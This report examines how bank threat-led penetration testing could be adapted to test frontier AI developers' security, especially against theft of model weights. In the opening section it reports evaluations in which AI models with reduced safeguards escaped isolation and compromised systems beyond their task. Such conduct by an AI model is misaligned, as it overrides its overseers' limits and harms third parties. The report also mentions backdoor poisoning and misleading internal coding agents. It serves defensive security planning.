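# Threat-led penetration testing in finance as a model for testing the security of AI developers

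## What threat-led testing is and why it is proposed for AI developers

A threat-led penetration test ("threat-led test") is an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems. Analysts first work out who would want to attack the organisation and how those attackers operate. Hired hackers then use the same methods, while a public authority oversees the exercise. The people who defend the organisation's networks do not know that the attack is a test. Financial regulators developed the method for banks, beginning with the Bank of England's CBEST scheme in 2014, and EU law now requires the most important financial firms to undergo a test at least every three years.

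Researchers have begun to propose similar tests for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main asset at stake is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. People worry most about top-tier state attackers, meaning leading states' intelligence or cyber services running high-priority operations. The bank schemes were not designed with model weights in mind, and how much of them carries over to AI developers is an open question.

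### Penetration tests, threat-led tests and model red teaming

In an ordinary penetration test, a company points testers at a web application or one part of its network and gets back a list of flaws and bad settings. The European Commission, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), accepts that such tests are detailed and useful, but objects that they often examine one system in isolation and so miss how an attack on a whole firm can use its people and procedures as well as its machines. An intruder might get in without any software flaw that a scan would have listed, by ringing the help desk, talking someone into resetting an employee's password and logging in as that employee, and then wait a month before touching anything valuable.

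A threat-led test covers the whole path of an attack. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) defines such testing as a framework that mimics the methods of real attackers and delivers a "controlled, bespoke, intelligence-led (red team) test" of a firm's critical live production systems. "Bespoke" and "intelligence-led" mean that the attack is based on evidence about who threatens this particular firm, rather than on a standard checklist. "Live production" means that the test runs on the firm's real network instead of a replica, so real staff are on shift and real customers could be harmed. "Controlled" means that someone inside the firm can stop the attack.

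In the similarly named "red teaming" of AI models, testers instead probe what a model will say or do. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the method used by the AI data company Scale AI. Testers send a model requests for help with hacking, then score each request separately from the model's response. On 1,849 such prompts, the leading open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. Other exercises measure a model's skill. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for hacking trials.

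All of these results are about the model, and they don't show whether someone could steal it. A model that refuses every harmful request may still be stored on a poorly secured server.

Evaluations of AI models sometimes expose weaknesses in a developer's defences by accident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes internal evaluations in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In a threat-led test, testers look for this kind of weakness deliberately.

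### The participants

The test authority is the public body that orders or oversees the test. In the UK, this role belongs to the Bank of England, including its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority. For the euro area's most significant banks, it belongs to the European Central Bank (ECB). The authority neither attacks the bank nor hires the attackers. Under the EU rules, it assigns each test a manager and at least one alternate. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to involve those people in the bank's ordinary supervision during the test.

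A control team inside the bank (the "control group" in CBEST) manages the test. Nobody else at the bank except top management should know about it. The control team hires a threat intelligence provider, which studies the likely attackers and the target and writes the attack scenarios, and a red team, which carries out the attack. The bank therefore chooses and pays its own testers. The authority influences their quality through accreditation in the UK and by being involved in choosing providers in the EU.

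The blue team are the bank's defenders, who do not know they are taking part. CBEST's list of stakeholders leaves them out. The Commission's reason for the secrecy is that security staff who expect a test will be more observant than on a normal working day, which would alter the outcome.

### The four phases of a CBEST test

The 2024 edition of *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's guide for participants in the scheme, divides a test into four phases and gives an indicative length for each.

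**Initiation** takes about 6 weeks. The regulator launches the test and the bank forms its control team. They settle the scope, starting from the bank's critical functions, which are activities whose failure or compromise would do serious harm beyond the organisation, such as settling payments for other banks. The control team then identifies the key systems that support those functions and what an attacker would have to do to them. It also hires the two outside providers.

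The **threat intelligence** phase takes about 10 weeks. The provider profiles the attackers likely to target the bank, collects what those attackers could learn about the systems in scope, and uses both to write scenarios. The red team comments throughout to make sure it can carry out the scenarios. The phase ends with a draft attack plan.

The penetration testing phase lasts about 14 weeks. The red team finalises its plan, attacks the bank, and reviews the results. It tries to reach flags, which are targets agreed in advance; reaching them shows that an attack would have succeeded. If the red team gets stuck, the control team may give it a leg-up, such as a login, so that it can still test the later stages of the attack. The red team also assesses how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, and the intelligence provider grades the bank's own threat intelligence work.

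**Closure** takes about 4 weeks. The bank finalises a remediation plan, a dated list of fixes agreed with its supervisor. The providers give the regulator their view of how the test went, and the regulator then supervises the fixes. The EU schemes also include purple teaming in this phase, in which the red and blue teams replay the attack together and try variations on it.

CBEST's indicative figures add up to 34 weeks, a little under eight months, but the regulators find that an average CBEST takes around 9 to 12 months. The Bank of England says the timing depends on how quickly the bank being tested can hire its providers, whether those providers are available, and what the remediation plan involves. It also warns against treating the figures as a fixed plan, and says the control team must plan for more than 14 weeks of testing if the agreed scope requires it. The EU rules estimate roughly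 4 weeks for gathering intelligence and require at least 12 weeks for the active attack alone, whereas CBEST's 14 weeks also include planning and review.

### Where the schemes came from and which of them bind

CBEST dates from June 2013, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended a programme to test and improve the core financial system's resilience to cyber attack. In *Managing cyber risk*, the speech that publicly launched the scheme on 10 June 2014, Gracie (2014) described participation as voluntary. He said that, for the first time, intelligence from UK government agencies fed directly into the tests and commercial intelligence firms had to meet accreditation standards. The Bank of England developed those standards with CREST, a non-profit body for the security-testing industry, and the intelligence firm Digital Shadows (Bank of England, 2014). In its launch statement,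 carried by Vigilance Security Magazine, CREST called CBEST the first initiative of its type led by any central bank.

The voluntary stage looked temporary almost from the start. Hamblin (2015), in *Mandatory cyber-testing just around the corner, says Bank*, found in the minutes of the Bank's court of directors that Gracie expected compulsory testing for "the bigger firms". Under the current guide, the regulator can request a CBEST as part of its supervisory cycle, a firm can ask for one itself, or an incident can prompt one. The guide still uses the word "request" and calls CBEST a guiding framework, but it is safe to infer that a large bank has little room to turn down a request from its supervisor.

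The ECB and the EU's national central banks published their own framework, TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), in May 2018. National authorities choose whether to adopt it, and according to the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* 20 countries have done so, including some outside the EU, such as Norway and Iceland. When the EU later made threat-led tests a legal duty in DORA, it required the detailed rules to follow TIBER-EU. The ECB then revised TIBER-EU to fit those rules.

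| Instrument | Date | Standing | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | 2014; guide of 2024 | Supervisory framework; the regulator requests a test | The UK procedure as a whole |
| TIBER-EU | 2018; revised January 2025 | Not binding in itself; authorities adopt it by choice | How to run a test, step by step |
| DORA, Articles 26 and 27 | Adopted December 2022; applicable since 17 January 2025 | Binding EU law | The duty to test, pooled tests, requirements for testers |
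| Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 | Published 18 June 2025 | Binding EU law | Which firms must test; roles, phases and minimum standards |
| ECB guide for significant banks | November 2025 | Guidance | How the ECB applies TIBER-EU to the DORA tests of banks it supervises |

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* states that DORA and the delegated regulation set out what is required, and TIBER-EU explains how to do it. Where they conflict, the law takes precedence. A voluntary TIBER test does not count towards a bank's DORA obligation, even though the procedure is much the same.

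The duty applies to a fairly short list of firms, including banks that regulators class as systemically important, central counterparties, central securities depositories, the leading trading venues, the largest insurers, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a listed firm if the firm's impact or risk does not justify a test. DORA also allows a pooled test, a single test of a shared supplier on behalf of several of its customers.

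Hong Kong's iCAST, Singapore's guidelines for adversarial attack simulation exercises and Australia's CORIE follow the same basic idea but differ in who runs the tests and how free firms are to decline them.

### Why stolen weights cannot be recalled

A bank can usually recover from an attack, at least partly, by restoring systems from backups, reissuing cards and sometimes reversing payments. If someone steals an AI model's weights, the developer may not even notice, because the thief only copies files, which leaves the originals in place and everything still working.

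A developer that notices the theft of its model's weights can do little about it. Safeguards such as monitoring requests, banning accounts and filtering answers run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a copy that the thief runs elsewhere. The stolen model keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, but the thief can train them out. The developer can't patch the stolen copy, and no one can confirm that every copy has been deleted. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in its 2024 study of the problem that stealing the weights would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

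The closest comparison to the theft of a model's weights is their deliberate publication by the developer. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) observes that the usual mitigations often fail after such a release. Theft is probably worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that make a legitimate developer cautious, and that stolen weights may come without any of the mitigations that can accompany an open release.

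There are some limits to the damage a stolen model could do. Running a frontier model takes so much computing hardware that most criminals could not make full use of one, though a major state could. A stolen model also becomes outdated as better ones appear. According to the same report, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the concern does not rest on past cases. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a competent intelligence service that had copied a set of weights would have every reason to keep quiet about it.

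The main argument for a simulated attack is that the loss from a real theft is permanent, so a theft is a poor way to find out that the defences were inadequate.

### What an attack can tell an outsider

Outsiders currently have to judge AI developers' security mostly from documents, and even a detailed promise is the company's own description of its security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluation group METR, found that developers commit to protecting their model weights against more sophisticated adversaries as their models become more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* describes less consistent commitments across the industry, with some developers promising security against cybercrime syndicates and insiders and others making no public commitment.

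In 2013, the Bank of England sent the largest banks, exchanges and clearing houses a questionnaire about how they managed cyber risk. The answers helped it compare firms and spot good practice. But Gracie said the exercise was "ultimately" self-assessment, which could not show whether the answers matched reality. He wanted a "direct readout" of whether a firm could withstand an attack.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose its policy requires two people to approve any access to the model weights. Someone reading the policy can judge whether the rule is sensible, but a red team can discover that an engineer made a second copy on a research cluster the rule does not cover, and that nobody was watching when that copy was taken out of the company. Such gaps can exist even when the developer wrote the policy in good faith.

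A successful attack proves that a way in exists, but a failed one proves only that this team did not find one in the weeks it had. The European Commission acknowledges that testers are limited by time, resources, and ethical and legal boundaries. A foreign intelligence service, by contrast, can wait for years, bribe an employee or threaten someone's family. If a commercial red team fails to reach a developer's weights, that is decent evidence that criminals would fail too, but weak evidence that a top-tier state attacker would.

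In the bank schemes, the supervisor is the outsider who learns the results. Test results are confidential, and the public gets at most an anonymised summary of themes across many tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) rules out a pass or fail. The attestation that a firm receives under DORA certifies that the test followed the rules, but does not show whether the red team got in. This suggests that copying the bank model for AI developers would inform a government agency but leave customers, rival developers and other states knowing little more than they do now.

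Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, identify a more basic gap, the lack of a common standard for red teaming AI companies at the level of the strongest attackers. Without one, there is no check that outsiders can verify. They drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked writing such a standard second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness. It did not make their top ten for importance, so they seem to have seen it as a cost-effective step more than a decisive one. Three of the authors, including two co-founders, work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming to frontier developers and could profit from the recommendation. They disclose this, and RAND had the paper reviewed by people who had no such interests and had seen the disclosure.

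As of December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to be under a scheme of this kind. Developers buy security red teaming privately from firms such as Irregular, but no test authority sets the scope or follows up on repairs. Governments run tests of models instead. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a voluntary American scheme that measures how well models can hack. In the UK, even model testing depends on developers' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that the AI Security Institute would not get access to the two companies' new models.

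OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes government-led red team exercises at American frontier companies that would focus more on tampering with models than on theft. The ECB lets any jurisdiction extend TIBER-EU to sectors outside finance, so the framework could be used for AI developers. DORA applies to them only indirectly. A bank's test can include its technology suppliers, so a developer whose model supports a critical function could presumably be included. The red team would then be targeting the bank's function, and the model's weights would matter only if they were on the attack path.

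## Choosing what to test, from a bank's critical functions to an AI developer's most valuable assets

Every threat-led test starts from a document that specifies what the red team will try to reach. The scenarios and the attack plan build on this document, so anything it omits is missing from the rest of the test. The UK and the EU each have an established way of writing it, but both start from an idea of harm that suits banks and is a poor fit for AI developers.

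### How CBEST sets the scope

Under the Bank of England's CBEST framework, the regulator starts by drafting a scope specification that names the bank's critical functions, which CBEST calls important business services. The bank provides these services to someone else, and their disruption could threaten UK financial stability, the bank's soundness, the protection of policyholders or the orderly running of markets, or could cause clients intolerable harm.

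In the next part, the control team proposes the key systems that each service depends on. It chooses them through an impact assessment and gives its reasons. A bank that settles payments for others might list its payment gateway, its database of balances and the tool that staff use to release held payments.

The regulator and the control team then agree on the compromise actions, which are what the red team should try to do to each system. An action can target confidentiality (reading or copying something secret), integrity (changing something without permission) or availability (stopping something from working). For the payment gateway, the red team might try to copy customers' payment records, redirect a transfer, or gain the power to shut the gateway down. The red team must consider every agreed action when it writes its attack plan, and it ranks them according to the threat intelligence.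 An executive at the bank signs the final document, and the control team must discuss any later change with the regulator.

### The European scope document

Under DORA, the bank proposes which functions to test. It has six months from the authority's notification to submit its scope document. The bank's management body and the test authority must both approve the document, and the authority checks that it is complete and would allow an effective test.

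The bank must list every critical function it has identified and explain why it left any out of the test. For each function in scope, it names the supporting systems, any outside supplier that runs them, the countries where the bank uses them, and preliminary flags. The European Commission tells banks to weigh a function's importance to financial stability, how easily another firm could take it over, and how many others depend on it. A function's symbolic or political status can also count.

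Under TIBER-EU, the ECB considers ten functions per firm an adequate maximum and wants at least one flag for each system. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) includes a worked example for interbank payments. Part of that function is handling payments for major financial institutions, which relies on the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network that banks use to exchange payment messages. One flag concerns availability, and to reach it the testers must show that they could disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT systems and so delay or stop transactions. Another concerns integrity and requires them to show that they could steal funds by changing the receiving accounts. Every flag needs this kind of detail so that everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as reaching it. The control team can still revise the flags as the intelligence comes in or as the attack develops.

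National authorities supply their own templates. For example, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026) from the Dutch central bank (DNB) calls the flags "crown jewels" and requires approval from the control team, a top executive and DNB's test team.

For AI developers, it would matter a good deal who makes the first choice. A banking regulator can name a bank's important services because it has supervised the bank for years. Authorities don't know any frontier developer that well, and they might not even know which unreleased models exist. The DORA arrangement therefore looks like the better starting point, since it would require the developer to produce a full list and defend every exclusion. The authority would still need enough technical staff to challenge that list.

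### A definition built on disruption

DORA defines a critical function mainly as one "the disruption of which would materially impair" a firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. The UK and current Dutch definitions are also based on disruption. This makes sense for banks, because if a large bank stops making payments, other firms soon run short of the money they were expecting.

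The bank schemes test for the theft of information, and DORA requires at least one scenario that includes a loss of confidentiality. But a function gets onto the list because interrupting it would be harmful, and what an attacker could copy from its systems is considered only afterwards.

Copying a model's weights does not interrupt any service. A model sold to the public might still be in scope indirectly, because customers depend on the service and its servers hold the weights. An unreleased model probably would not be, since it provides no service to anyone outside the company, yet it may be the asset most worth stealing. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece about rivalry between the US and China, argues that theft of these internal models is the greater danger. They are, it says, ahead of anything on sale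 and may help to automate AI research.

The usual way of measuring impact has the same bias. The ECB lets firms draw on the business impact analysis they already do for continuity planning. Suppose a developer keeps a spare copy of its best model on a research server. A continuity planner would rank that server near the bottom, because one team would lose a few days if it failed, but a thief would value it as highly as the main weight store.

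*AI Integrity* judges that market incentives already deal well with availability at AI developers, because outages lose them revenue and customers, while confidentiality is only partly addressed and integrity gets too little attention. If that is right, the financial definition centres on loss of availability, the harm that an AI developer has most reason to prevent without being told to.

None of the bank schemes contains a replacement definition, so this one is inference. An authority could treat an activity as critical if its disruption, unauthorised copying or undetected alteration would seriously harm people outside the developer. It could then rank activities partly by whether the harm is reversible. Under that test, safeguarding the weights is a critical function even if the model has no customers.

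One of DORA's criteria would also need to be adapted. A bank's function is more critical when no other firm could take it over quickly, whereas the importance of protecting weights depends on whether a thief could get an equally capable model elsewhere. RAND therefore leaves openly published models out of its study, since guarding particular copies no longer serves a purpose. The scope of a developer's tests should therefore change from one test to the next, as rivals catch up with its older models.

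DORA also counts a function as critical if its defective performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with the conditions of its licence or with financial services law. If a law required developers to protect their weights, an authority could copy that part of the definition with little change. But any gaps in that law would then also be gaps in the scope of the tests.

### A developer's candidate assets

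RAND also uses the phrase "crown jewels", for what an attacker gets by compromising a model's weights. The weights combine the results of everything expensive in AI development, including computing power, data and research. A thief who has them needs only hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture to use the model, and the structure of the weights may reveal that architecture.

Weights are also kept in more than one place. RAND considers five environments that need protection, each of which may need its own copy of the weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary,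 infeasible or unjustified.

Unpublished training methods are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes them as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, but a thief with the necessary hardware and engineers can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards.

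These methods are recorded in code, documents and chat messages and remembered by staff, and some are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human routes, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. A red team can test whether it can reach a document or a chat channel, but it can do little to measure what 300 researchers remember.

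The training pipeline matters because an attacker may prefer changing a model to stealing it. *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. An attacker could subvert a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. The report cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. A bank that suspects a false entry in its ledger can compare it with other firms' records, but an AI developer has no similar independent record against which to check a model's behaviour.

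A threat-led test can't cover some of this. An attacker can plant poisoned text on public websites and wait for a developer to collect it, without breaking into anything. Red teams would struggle to copy that method safely, since other developers might collect the same text. But they can test whether an intruder could alter the data, filters or training code inside the company.

The systems that serve models to customers are the closest equivalent to a bank's critical functions, because if they fail, businesses that rely on the model stop work. These systems also hold customers' prompts, and they could give an attacker a route to the model's weights, which a machine must access to run the model. RAND notes that the public service has to be online almost constantly, which limits how far a developer can isolate these systems.

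Internal AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on the company's systems, have no obvious counterpart in the bank templates. According to *AI Integrity*, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. An agent that does this much work needs permission to read and change code, and an attacker who fed it misleading instructions might be able to use those permissions without stealing a password. The agents are therefore best treated as key systems with their own flags, even though most of the harm would come through the other assets.

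### A worked example

Larkfield is a fictional frontier developer with 1,200 employees, headquarters in San Francisco and a research office in London. It sells access to one model and has a stronger, unreleased one. Each model's weights take up about two terabytes.

Larkfield trains its models on a dedicated cluster in an American data centre owned by a cloud company, Host A. It keeps the finished weights there in an encrypted store, with a backup at another of Host A's sites. Researchers work with other copies on a separate cluster. Customers reach the released model through servers at Host A and at a second company, Host B, in the United States and Ireland. A government customer runs an older model on its own premises.

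Forty engineers can read the weight files directly. Another 300 researchers can run jobs that load the weights but are not supposed to be able to copy them. A few dozen of the hosts' administrators can reach the physical machines. The unreleased model powers coding agents that can read most of Larkfield's code, propose changes to it and start small training jobs.

Larkfield's scope document might contain these entries. The flags are illustrations and do not come from any existing scheme.

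| Function | Key systems | Compromise action | Harmless flag | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding model weights | Weight store, backup, research cluster, serving machines | Confidentiality: copy the weights out of the company | A dummy file of two terabytes, with a code phrase inside; the red team moves it to its own server and reads back the phrase | A state or criminal group runs the model without safeguards, and nobody can recall it |
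| Protecting unpublished training methods | Code repositories, internal documents, chat | Confidentiality: read a restricted method | A memo about an invented method in a restricted folder; the red team quotes its code phrase | A hostile state builds more capable models sooner |
| Training models that nobody has tampered with | Training data store, data filters, training code | Integrity: change data or code unnoticed | A marker record that the red team adds to a folder no training run uses | Users rely on a model with a hidden backdoor |
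| Serving models to customers | Customer gateway, servers at Hosts A and B | Availability: gain the power to stop the service. Confidentiality: read customers' prompts | Control of one server that carries no customer traffic; a message in a dummy customer's account | Customers lose a service they depend on, or attackers read their private data |
| Running internal coding agents | Agent platform, agents' credentials | Integrity: make an agent act outside its task | An empty file with an agreed name, which an agent creates in a restricted repository | The attacker gains a fast route to the harms above |

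The dummy weight file has to be as large as the real one. RAND points out that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and a red team that only had to fetch a short text file could succeed without meeting the controls that limit or monitor large transfers. Larkfield should encrypt the dummy the same way as the real weights, because an attacker who leaves with an encrypted file and no key has not stolen a usable model. The code phrase shows that the red team got both the file and the key.

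The dummy file also needs the same access rules and monitoring as the files around it. If the alarms cover only the real weights, the test will make Larkfield look weaker than it is. Someone on the control team has to create the file discreetly, because an ordinary request to the storage team could reveal the test.

A flag in the training pipeline proves less, because adding a marker record shows that an intruder could have changed the training data, but not that the change would have survived the filters or altered the finished model. *AI Integrity* proposes red team exercises that would address the two questions separately. Teams from American intelligence agencies would test the infrastructure, and private companies would attempt to poison the models. Larkfield's scope covers only the infrastructure.

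Larkfield would have to guard the document, since a list of every copy of the weights would help an attacker find them. The Dutch template calls for firms to use a code name and leave out details that could identify them. This would give an AI developer less protection, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a reader could probably guess which one the document describes.

### How scoping goes wrong

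A firm can shape the scope of a test to get a good result. The Bank of England cites excluding vulnerable or important systems as an example of manipulation, and it makes the outside providers responsible for reporting their suspicions to the regulator. This safeguard is useful but fairly weak, because the provider would be reporting the client that pays it. It also depends on the provider knowing that the missing system exists.

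Honest omissions may be the bigger problem for AI developers. A Larkfield researcher might have copied the unreleased model to a test machine in March and forgotten about it. The machine would then be missing from the scope document because nobody on the control team had heard of it. RAND warns that attackers can still steal the weights through a less secure copy, however good the security is elsewhere. It treats centralising copies on a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other protections. Developers should therefore search for stray copies before writing the scope document, and the test authority could ask to see the results.

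The European rules only partly make up for an incomplete list. The ECB lets testers enter and move through any part of a firm's IT estate to reach their targets, so Larkfield's red team could pass through the forgotten machine, but its goal would still be the flag in the main weight store. The Commission forbids testers to add out-of-scope systems without authorisation, and the control team lead and the authority's test managers must approve any change to the target systems or flags. The red team might find an easier way to steal the model but have no agreed way to count it.

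Larkfield could avoid this by defining the target as any usable copy of the weights, wherever it is. If the red team found an unlisted copy, it would prove that it could read the file, leave it in place and tell the control team at once. Larkfield would still have to specify in the scope what happens when the copy is on a machine belonging to a cloud host or customer, which Larkfield cannot authorise anyone to attack.

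Under TIBER-EU, banks may include test systems and backups in a test, provided this doesn't interfere with testing the critical functions. AI developers should have to include any that hold model weights, because a thief who steals a backup of a model has the model itself. A stolen backup of a bank's payment system wouldn't by itself let the thief make payments.

A scope can also direct the red team to the wrong part of the company. Suppose Larkfield's document names "corporate IT" as a key system. The red team tricks an employee into giving up a password, takes over the staff directory and reads the chief executive's email. The board would be alarmed, but it would learn little about the security of the weights if they sit on a separate network with separate logins. If the red team instead failed to break into the office network, the board might conclude that the weights were safe, even though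 an attacker could have reached them through a serving machine or an engineer with direct access.

Office systems still belong in the scope because an intruder looking for training methods might find what they need in internal messages. The Cipher Brief reports that a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. Larkfield should therefore tie its office systems to the flag for training methods, and set a separate flag that the red team can reach only by getting to the weights.

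Under TIBER-EU, a function can be in scope and still not be attacked, because the scenarios are chosen after the scope is set. The attestation that a bank receives under DORA lists the functions in scope and, where relevant, those the test did not cover. An authority testing AI developers could go further and require every test to include at least one attack on the model weights.

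## Turning threat intelligence into attack scenarios

After the scope document sets the red team's targets, the threat intelligence provider works out who would want to reach them and by what route. This requires evidence about real attackers, but there is little public evidence about the states that might attack AI developers.

### The firm as an attacker sees it

CBEST providers begin with a targeting report, based on the kind of research an attacker would do beforehand. The provider looks for weak points in the bank's people, procedures and computer systems, using both deliberately published and leaked information, and groups its findings by the key systems in scope. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) lists typical findings, including staff passwords, web addresses that people could mistake for the bank's own, software with exploitable flaws, employees'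 social media posts, and ways into the buildings.

The provider avoids touching the bank's systems where it can, because probing them might alert the blue team. If it finds a serious weakness, it must tell the control team at once, and the bank may fix it. The red team may then simulate the weakness during the attack, so the fix does not disadvantage the red team.

The Bank of England admits that limits of time, law and ethics prevent this research from matching what a real attacker could do. Information about a bank's internal network is often the hardest to get legitimately, and critical functions leave few traces on the public internet.

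To make up for this, the bank gives the provider inside information, including a business and technical overview of each system in scope, the bank's own threat assessment, details of recent attacks and a list of important suppliers. The bank can also share internal project names and naming conventions, which help the provider recognise leaked material that nobody had noticed. The Bank of England calls this a "grey box" approach because the provider knows more than an outsider but less than an employee.

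AI developers would probably need to give the provider more inside information than banks do. A foreign intelligence service that had studied a developer for two years could well know how its weight store is laid out, and a provider has no lawful way to find that out in ten weeks. But the provider would then rely on the control team's understanding of the company, including any mistakes in it. The provider should do its outside research before it reads the inside information, and report any differences between the two.

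### Scoring the attackers

The provider next decides which attackers matter. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Report Specification* (2024), written for a lighter sister scheme of CBEST, sets out how to score them. The provider rates an attacker's capability as high, medium or low based on its resources, skills, resolve, willingness to take risks and ability to get into the target. It also scores the attacker's activity. An attacker with a known incident in the past 30 days is "very active", and one with no known incident for more than 60 days is "inactive". The two scores together give the severity of the threat, and the most severe threats normally become scenarios.

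The provider also rates each source, from always reliable to untested, and each piece of information, from known to be true to believed false.

Under TIBER-EU, the provider ranks attackers by intent and capability, gives evidence of motive and explains why it left others out. The ECB illustrates the reasoning with an invented state group that has disrupted infrastructure across Europe. The group recently caused a two-week outage at a payment processor, and its government has now ordered it to look for a way into European payment institutions.

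A good attacker profile changes what the red team does. In one STAR-FS example, a state wants the ability to disrupt a British bank's high-frequency trading in a future crisis. It prefers several hidden, lasting ways in to one quick break-in, and it may target the lawyers who work with the traders rather than the general help desk. The red team can therefore drop activities that don't fit this attacker.

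The activity score would work badly for AI developers. If a state service copied a model's weights without anyone noticing, it would have no known recent incidents, so the provider would rate it inactive. The attackers who hide best would therefore rank lowest. However, STAR-FS lets a firm choose scenarios by other criteria. An authority testing AI developers could use this option to score top-tier state attackers on capability and motive alone.

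### The TIBER-EU report and its scenarios

A TIBER-EU intelligence report must contain:

- the scope of the research, including the functions covered, their locations, the languages in use, the relevant technology suppliers and the period of the research;
- the usable intelligence found about the firm;
- an analysis of the wider threat, covering at least geopolitics, the economy and trends in technology;
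- profiles of the attackers that may target the firm, with their motives, likely targets and methods;
- at least three scenarios that follow an attack from beginning to end.

The provider starts with a longlist, usually of six or more short scenarios, which together cover every function in scope. The control team, the red team and the authority's test manager meet to discuss it, and the head of the control team picks at least three scenarios. One must involve a loss of availability, one a loss of integrity and one a loss of confidentiality. The provider then develops the chosen scenarios in detail, and the test manager approves the finished report. The ECB expects the whole phase to take four to six weeks.

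At most one of the chosen scenarios may be a "scenario X", which does not have to be based on an observed threat. The provider can use it to try methods that nobody has seen yet but that it expects to appear. If the parties choose no scenario X at this stage, they can agree to turn one of the other scenarios into one during the attack. For ordinary scenarios too, the ECB expects providers to consider where an attacker will go next and not rely only on historical data.

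The required mix of scenarios would need to change for AI developers. If *AI Integrity* is right that developers already have a market incentive to prevent outages, the availability scenario would use a good part of the test on the harm that least needs testing. An authority could replace it with a second confidentiality scenario, so that one covers model weights and the other covers unpublished training methods.

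CBEST adds that the parties should always analyse and discuss scenarios involving malicious insiders and suppliers. The insider may act alone or on behalf of someone else. The red team and the control team agree on the simulated insider's access and knowledge of the business. They should consider using real employees' profiles and live devices, which make the simulation more realistic and harder for the blue team to spot. The Bank of England values these scenarios because they test controls inside the network, where defences may be weaker than at the edge.

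Experts consulted for RAND's 2024 study of model weight security generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. It would be sensible to require at least one insider scenario in every test of an AI developer, rather than only requiring that such scenarios be discussed.

### From scenario to test plan

The regulator holds a three-hour validation workshop with the control team, the intelligence provider and the red team provider, and should receive the intelligence reports at least a week beforehand. The intelligence provider presents its findings, the regulator comments, and the red team presents a draft attack plan. The reports become final only after the intelligence provider has incorporated the regulator's comments.

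The draft plan has to link every test step to a scenario and to a key system in the scope document. The Bank of England calls this link the "golden thread". Scenarios often overlap, so the red team can merge the parts they share. For example, if two scenarios begin with a stolen login, the red team can test that step once and then continue towards two different systems.

For each step, the final plan gives the preparations needed, the flag, the result that would count as success, any help the red team may request and the expected timing. The providers describe the steps in a common vocabulary, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. When the blue team misses a step, the bank can then see which attacker would have benefited and which system was exposed. It can also justify the cost of a repair with evidence that real attackers work this way.

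Three hours may be enough for a regulator that has reviewed many bank scenarios. The first tests of AI developers would need longer, because the authority would have to judge whether a proposed attack route through a training cluster made technical sense.

### Probable attacks and possible ones

The Bank of England wants scenarios to show what is probable rather than what is theoretically possible, and the ECB has much the same rule. This makes sense because a test can cover only a few of the many conceivable attacks. Executives are also more likely to pay for repairs if they cannot dismiss the attack as far-fetched.

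But the rule depends on people being able to observe attackers well enough to judge what is probable. This is roughly true of criminals who attack banks, since they strike often and their victims usually notice the missing money, but much less true of the most capable states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced methods.

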